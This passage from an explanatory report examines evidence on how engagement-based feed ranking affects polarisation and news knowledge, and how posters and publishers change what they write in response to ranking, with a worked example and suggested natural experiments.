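| Five alternative rankings (Stray and colleagues) | Recognition of true headlines; guesses about the other party's support for violence | None detected overall | Fell by 0.027 standard deviations |

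The only clear change in factual beliefs was therefore a loss of knowledge that came from removing content. Across the five rankings overall, news knowledge fell by 0.147 standard deviations among people who weren't Democrats but didn't change significantly among Democrats. Stray and colleagues tested many subgroups, so this difference may be chance, but it is worth checking in later trials.

The survey question about political violence comes closest to testing selection neglect. Participants estimated how far an average member of the other party would consider such violence justified. People who mistake the angriest posts in their feeds for a fair sample of their opponents should guess too high, and a calmer feed should lower their guesses. None of the five rankings significantly changed the guesses. Participants also reported how far they supported violence themselves, so the researchers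 could in principle have compared the guesses with the other party's real answers, but they report only whether the guesses rose or fell.

Anderson, Byles and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment*, experimentally improved people's feelings about the other party and then asked which news stories they would share. This had no measurable effect on their intentions to share true or false stories, or on the difference between the two. The experiment measured sharing, not belief, but it gives little reason to assume that a ranking which reduces hostility will also make people better informed. None of these experiments compared rankings on a live platform by the accuracy of people's forecasts, as Burton and colleagues did in the laboratory.

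### Judging small effects

A fall of 0.027 standard deviations in affective polarisation would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Stray and colleagues prefer to compare the result with the historical trend. The gap in warmth between the parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so a fall of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of growth. However, measured in standard deviations, the same result would equal about one year of growth, because Cunningham estimates that affective polarisation grew by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, or about 0.0275 a year.

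The 1.5 degrees reported by Stray and colleagues is not directly comparable with the 2.1 found by Piccardi and colleagues, although Stray and colleagues describe the two as similar. The first figure is the change in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, while the second is the change in warmth towards the other party alone. In Stray and colleagues' larger experiment, about half of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own side. If warmth followed the same pattern, feelings towards the other party improved by only about 0.7 degrees.

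The positive and null results are also closer than they appear from their headlines. An effect of 0.027 would be below Cunningham's limit of 0.03 for Meta's three experiments. Much of the disagreement is over whether an effect this size matters.

One argument that a small average effect matters is that it could still mean many fewer people at the extremes. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve and everyone becomes less hostile by 0.027 standard deviations. The share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would fall from 2.28% to 2.13%. Among the 231 million people in the United States who used Facebook every month in late 2020, that is more than 300,000 fewer very hostile people. This assumes that the most hostile people change as much as everyone else, which an average cannot show. They might change the least, or a few people might change a lot and the rest not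 at all.

The argument also depends on hostility having consequences. A small drop in vaccination rates clearly leads to more deaths, but a one-degree change in warmth doesn't correspond to any fixed change in votes or violence. Stray and colleagues found no change in support for partisan violence, and they acknowledge that other researchers have found limited evidence linking affective polarisation to undemocratic attitudes. The strongest practical argument for changing the ranking is that the change reaches every user and can continue indefinitely. Other attempts to reduce polarisation have lowered it by an average of 5.4 degrees, according to a 2025 review that Stray and colleagues cite, but most were single sessions whose effects may not last.

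There are good reasons to think a permanent change would have larger effects. The extension recorded an average of only about eight and a half minutes of use a day across the three platforms, although half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Most of their feeds, on phones and other platforms, did not change. Piccardi and colleagues asked people to use X only in a browser and recorded an average of 44 minutes a day, which might partly explain their larger result. Neither experiment changed what participants' friends saw or what anyone had a reason to post.

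Other features of the experiments could exaggerate the effects. The participants were willing to let researchers alter their feeds, and Piccardi and colleagues admitted only partisans whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. People who seldom see politics would have less to gain from a calmer feed. Both teams asked participants how they felt, so some may have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. That seems unlikely to explain much of the result on X, where 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience and two groups moved in opposite directions. The high dropout rate in the longer experiment is harder to dismiss, even though people left the treated and control groups at similar rates.

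Nobody knows how large these biases are, so they can't be subtracted from one another. A platform, unlike researchers with browser extensions, could measure some of them by applying a new ranking to whole towns or groups of friends, on phones as well as computers, and leaving other towns or groups unchanged.

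## Posters and publishers: how ranking changes what gets written

Ranking selects from what people write, but people also consider what does well when they decide what to write. If posters notice that stories of harm reach more readers, they will look for more such stories. The candidate pool then changes for everyone, so the patient in the first example could switch to a chronological feed and still see ten alarming posts about the medicine.

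In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November, Clementson (2026) argues that engagement ranking acts as a selection environment for messages, in which ranking rewards some posts, posters learn what spreads, and the supply of information gradually changes. The supply could change because posters adapt, or because those whose style already suits the ranking gain followers while others give up.

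Clementson starts from the apparent conflict between the null result on Facebook and Instagram and the later shift in opinions on X. Both experiments tested whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it. Clementson wants researchers to also ask how repeated ranking affects the messages available to anyone, and argues that this would improve audits and platform design. The political scientist Kevin Munger had made a similar point about Meta's experiments, arguing that the feedback audiences give to producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media.

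Weak effects on readers are compatible with either a large effect on the supply of posts or none. The argument that ranking changes supply therefore needs separate evidence from posters' behaviour.

### Why feed experiments miss the change

Suppose that 40% of the evidence about a medicine points to harm, and that posters at first share it in proportion. Ranking favours findings of harm with a selection ratio of 1.5. Posters then learn which findings spread, and become twice as likely to share a finding of harm as a finding of no harm. The table shows the percentage of each feed that points to harm.

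| | Before posters adapt | After posters adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 40% | 57% |
| Ranked feed | 50% | 67% |

An experiment that moves a few thousand people from one feed to the other compares the two rows within a single column, and it would find a difference of about 10 points in either column. It would not detect that the ranked feed has gone from 10 points above the evidence to 27, or that chronological feeds are now 17 points above it too. A few thousand participants also would not give posters a reason to write differently.

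### What parties and publishers told Facebook

The best-known evidence on how ranking affects what publishers produce concerns Facebook's January 2018 change, which gave comments and reshares many more points than likes. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes an email that Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, sent to Facebook that autumn. A BuzzFeed list mocking things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", and listed "fad/junky science" among the content doing well.

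Political parties made similar complaints. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and that the team explicitly attributed this to the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India said much the same. According to CBS News' *European political parties complained*, the report says parties felt the change had "forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook" and had led them into more extreme policy positions.

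This testimony comes from people who knew why they had changed their posts, which cannot be learned by counting posts. But they had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that attacks its opponents may prefer to say an algorithm made it do so. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

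The Polish parties' claims can be partly checked. In a *Washington Post* report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, examined the main parties' official pages. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be widely shared, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. So the reward seems to have changed as the parties said. Their own posts fit their account less well, because Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski could not see the unofficial pages where much of the fighting took place, and Facebook's report did not name the party that went to 80% negative posts.

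Poland may also have a case of selection without learning. The far-right Confederation party formed in late 2018, so it had no earlier style to abandon. By 2021 it had 664,000 followers, more than any other Polish party, although it held only 11 seats in parliament. The head of its social media team said the party was good at emotional messages and credited Facebook with about 70% of its electoral success. If that is roughly right, Polish politics on Facebook could have become angrier without any established party changing its tone. But the party's young and enthusiastic supporters might have produced much of the same result under a different ranking system.

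Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports an analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on divisive topics had risen on Facebook. That is evidence of what succeeded there, but publishers might have been writing the same articles all along.

### What pages posted after ranking changed

A more direct test is to count what pages posted before and after a ranking change. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. They retrieved 193 million posts from 2012 to 2023 from a sample of those pages and used a language model to identify the political ones. For each of three ranking changes, they projected the earlier trend forward and compared the projection with what happened.

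| Change to Facebook's ranking | Political share of posts | Number of political posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2016: more from friends and family | No clear change for two years, then up to +9.1% by year four | +4.2% in the first year |
| 2018: "meaningful social interactions" | +15.5% in the first year, +22.1% by year four | Less than 1% change |
| 2021: less news and civic content | No clear change | About −0.5% |

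The figures are relative to the projection, so a 15.5% rise would take a political share of 18%, the average in these data, to about 21%.

Zaman and colleagues interpret the 2018 result as Facebook filtering non-political posts out of people's feeds. But their data record what the pages published, not what appeared in feeds, so a post that Facebook had pushed down would still count. If the estimate is right, the pages themselves must have changed what they posted. With the number of political posts flat, a 15.5% rise in their share implies about 13% fewer posts overall and roughly 16% fewer non-political ones. That would be a different supply effect from Peretti's, with pages posting less of everything except politics, perhaps because their other posts no longer reached anyone.

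The method can't rule out other causes, because it compares Facebook with its own past rather than with a platform that didn't change its ranking. The presidential election is an obvious alternative explanation for the 2016 result, since the ranking change came in June of that year. A count of political posts also can't show whether the posts became angrier or less representative of the evidence.

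Publishers don't always respond to a loss of reach by posting less. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares news outlets with pages that a demotion of news shouldn't affect, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the NFL. Reactions to news fell, but the outlets kept posting about as often as before. This is better evidence about ranking than a before-and-after comparison of news outlets alone. However, the outlets could have changed their headlines or choice of stories without changing how often they posted.

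Interviews from 2018 suggest that some newsrooms responded by posting more. For *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change*, Cornia, Sehl and colleagues spoke to 21 editors and managers at 12 European newspapers and broadcasters. Organisations that had increased their activity on Facebook generally lost fewer interactions than the others, and some gained. But they found no clear pattern that explained the differences, and organisations whose posts were already doing well might have had more reason to post.

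### How posters learn what audiences reward

Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy, a website known for its emotional headlines, routinely learned which headlines got the most clicks by showing different visitors different headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these randomised tests, covering about 105,000 versions of stories. For a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

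The 2.3% is a relative increase in the click rate. Readers clicked about 5.7 million times on more than 370 million views, or 15 times per thousand, so an extra negative word would bring roughly one more click for every 2,800 views. That is too few for a reader to notice, but a publisher that keeps the winning headline in thousands of tests will drift towards negative wording even if none of its editors wants to. The headlines in each test describe the same story, so they can become more alarming without any change in the facts.

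Aubin Le Quere and Ebersole report in *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* that a caching problem probably prevented proper random assignment in tests run between June 2013 and January 2014, which could affect 22% of the archive's experiments. The Upworthy Research Archive (2024) reports that seven teams who had published causal findings from the data repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

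These tests took place on Upworthy's own website, with no recommender choosing between the headlines. They establish that readers click more often on headlines with negative words, but they are not evidence about the effects of Facebook's ranking.

Individual users learn from feedback too. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) found that people who received likes and shares for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. People were also influenced by how much outrage those around them expressed. According to the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, likes and shares had the most influence on people in politically moderate networks. Such feedback could therefore spread outrage to groups where it had not been the norm.

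Molly Crockett, the senior author, called the amplification of outrage a clear consequence of a business model that optimises for engagement. The study supports only part of that claim, because likes also exist in chronological feeds and the researchers did not vary the ranking. A later experiment by Brady's team, described in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, provides some of the missing evidence. An engagement-based feed made moral, emotional and in-group posts more visible, and after an election its users saw 57.3% more political posts than users of chronological feeds. If ranking puts outraged posts in front of more people, more people can like them, and the likes then encourage more outrage. The two studies support separate steps in this process, but neither tested whether changing the ranking changes what people write.

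Toxic posts may also win politicians votes. Elliot Motte analysed every tweet by members of the US Congress from 2017 to 2022. Toxic tweets earned more engagement, though the gain was smaller for politicians who were often toxic. In the week after a burst of such tweets, more survey respondents said they would vote for the politician. The increase came mainly from the politician's own side, and opponents became less supportive. Politicians would therefore have a reason to post insults under any ranking that let supporters see them.

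Lin reports in *Some politicians who share harmful information are rewarded with more clicks* that US state legislators who posted unverified claims or used uncivil language at tense moments could gain or lose visibility.

### Creators who write for the algorithm

People who make videos and posts for a living often try to work out what a recommender promotes. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) summarises research in which some creators came to believe recommenders favour provocative content and changed theirs to match. In *The Pin of Shame*, Shim and Jhaver (2025) studied creators who pin a hostile comment to the top of the discussion under their own post. Some knew it would be unpleasant but did it anyway because they thought controversy would bring more viewers.

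These posters say that how they expect the ranking to behave affects what they post, along with their audience's taste. Shim and Jhaver call their belief about the ranking a folk theory, and it could be wrong. But a false rumour about an algorithm can change the pool of posts as much as a real ranking weight does. For example, the claim that one report on X cancels 468 likes misread the formula, but it might still have made some posters more cautious.

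Writing for a ranking does not necessarily make content worse. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) mathematically models an ad-funded platform that decides who sees each post and creators who decide how much effort to put in. If only posts above a certain quality get an audience, able creators do just enough to reach that level and less able ones drop out. The platform may also show posts to people who get little from them, because the prospect of a larger audience leads creators to make better posts for the viewers who do care. The effect on what gets written therefore depends on what the platform rewards. In the model, quality means whatever viewers value, which may not include a fair account of the evidence.

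*CHASE* (2026) simulates creators who rewrite their documents over 20 rounds to rank higher with a language model. The ranking model stays fixed, and control experiments separate the effect of pursuing rank from the effect of rewriting itself. Across six subject areas, the features that the ranking rewarded became less aligned with independent judgements of quality, although the wider effects varied a good deal between subjects.

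This is the cleanest demonstration that ranking alone can change what gets written, but it is also the furthest from a social media feed, because the ranker scores text for a search system and does not predict likes or replies. The speed of adaptation does carry over to feeds. A human team might take months to learn which posts spread, whereas an account that generates its posts automatically could try 20 versions in an afternoon. That would matter most where accurate but unrepresentative stories are plentiful, since the software would not need to invent any.

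### An old habit or a new one?

Editors said "if it bleeds, it leads" long before recommender algorithms existed, so perhaps posters are simply giving audiences what they have always wanted.

The best support for this objection comes from *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low quality news*, a comparison of seven social media platforms. On every platform, a user's posts linking to lower-quality news received more engagement on average than their other news posts. Because the comparison is within each user, the difference can't be explained by popular accounts sharing worse sources. The pattern held even without ranking algorithms, so audience preferences may explain it.

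The same comparison raises a difficulty for the supply argument. Higher-quality news was much more common on these platforms and received far more engagement in total. If posters only chased engagement per post, lower-quality news should have been replacing it. Many posters evidently care about other things too, such as their reputation or being right.

Ranking could still increase the reward for following an old preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarming post gets 120 likes in a chronological feed and a calm one gets 100. A recommender that responds to the early difference might show the alarming post to twice as many people, giving it 240 likes to the calm post's 100. The audience's taste is the same in both cases, but a poster who compares the likes now sees a much stronger reason to write alarming posts.

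To measure that added effect, researchers need the ranking to change while audiences stay the same. They can follow the same posters on two platforms when only one changes its formula. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study that did this for local party organisations in the United States. On Facebook, shares of Republican parties' posts roughly doubled relative to Democratic ones by the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often. Twitter had no similar shift. The researchers were cautious about the cause. Their result concerns how much posts were shared, but the same comparison would work for how posts were worded, provided the parties didn't post identical text on both sites.

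A platform could run a better test by randomising posters instead of readers. It could give replies less weight when ranking some accounts' posts, leave the other accounts unchanged, and compare what the two groups wrote six months later. X accidentally created a smaller opportunity to test this in August 2026, when it published its weights and posters learned how highly it valued a copied link. If posts asking readers to copy the link became common that week, the cause would be knowledge of the ranking, because readers' tastes did not change that quickly.

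Australia may soon provide the largest test. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes the Australian government's move to make chronological feeds the default and suggests that other countries could treat it as a trial. The change would alter the incentives of anyone who writes mainly for Australians, such as local newspapers and state politicians. Researchers could compare their posts with those of their counterparts in New Zealand, and count how many posts on a contested question take each side. The comparison would fail if most Australians switched ranking back on. Researchers would also need to start collecting both groups' posts before the default changes.
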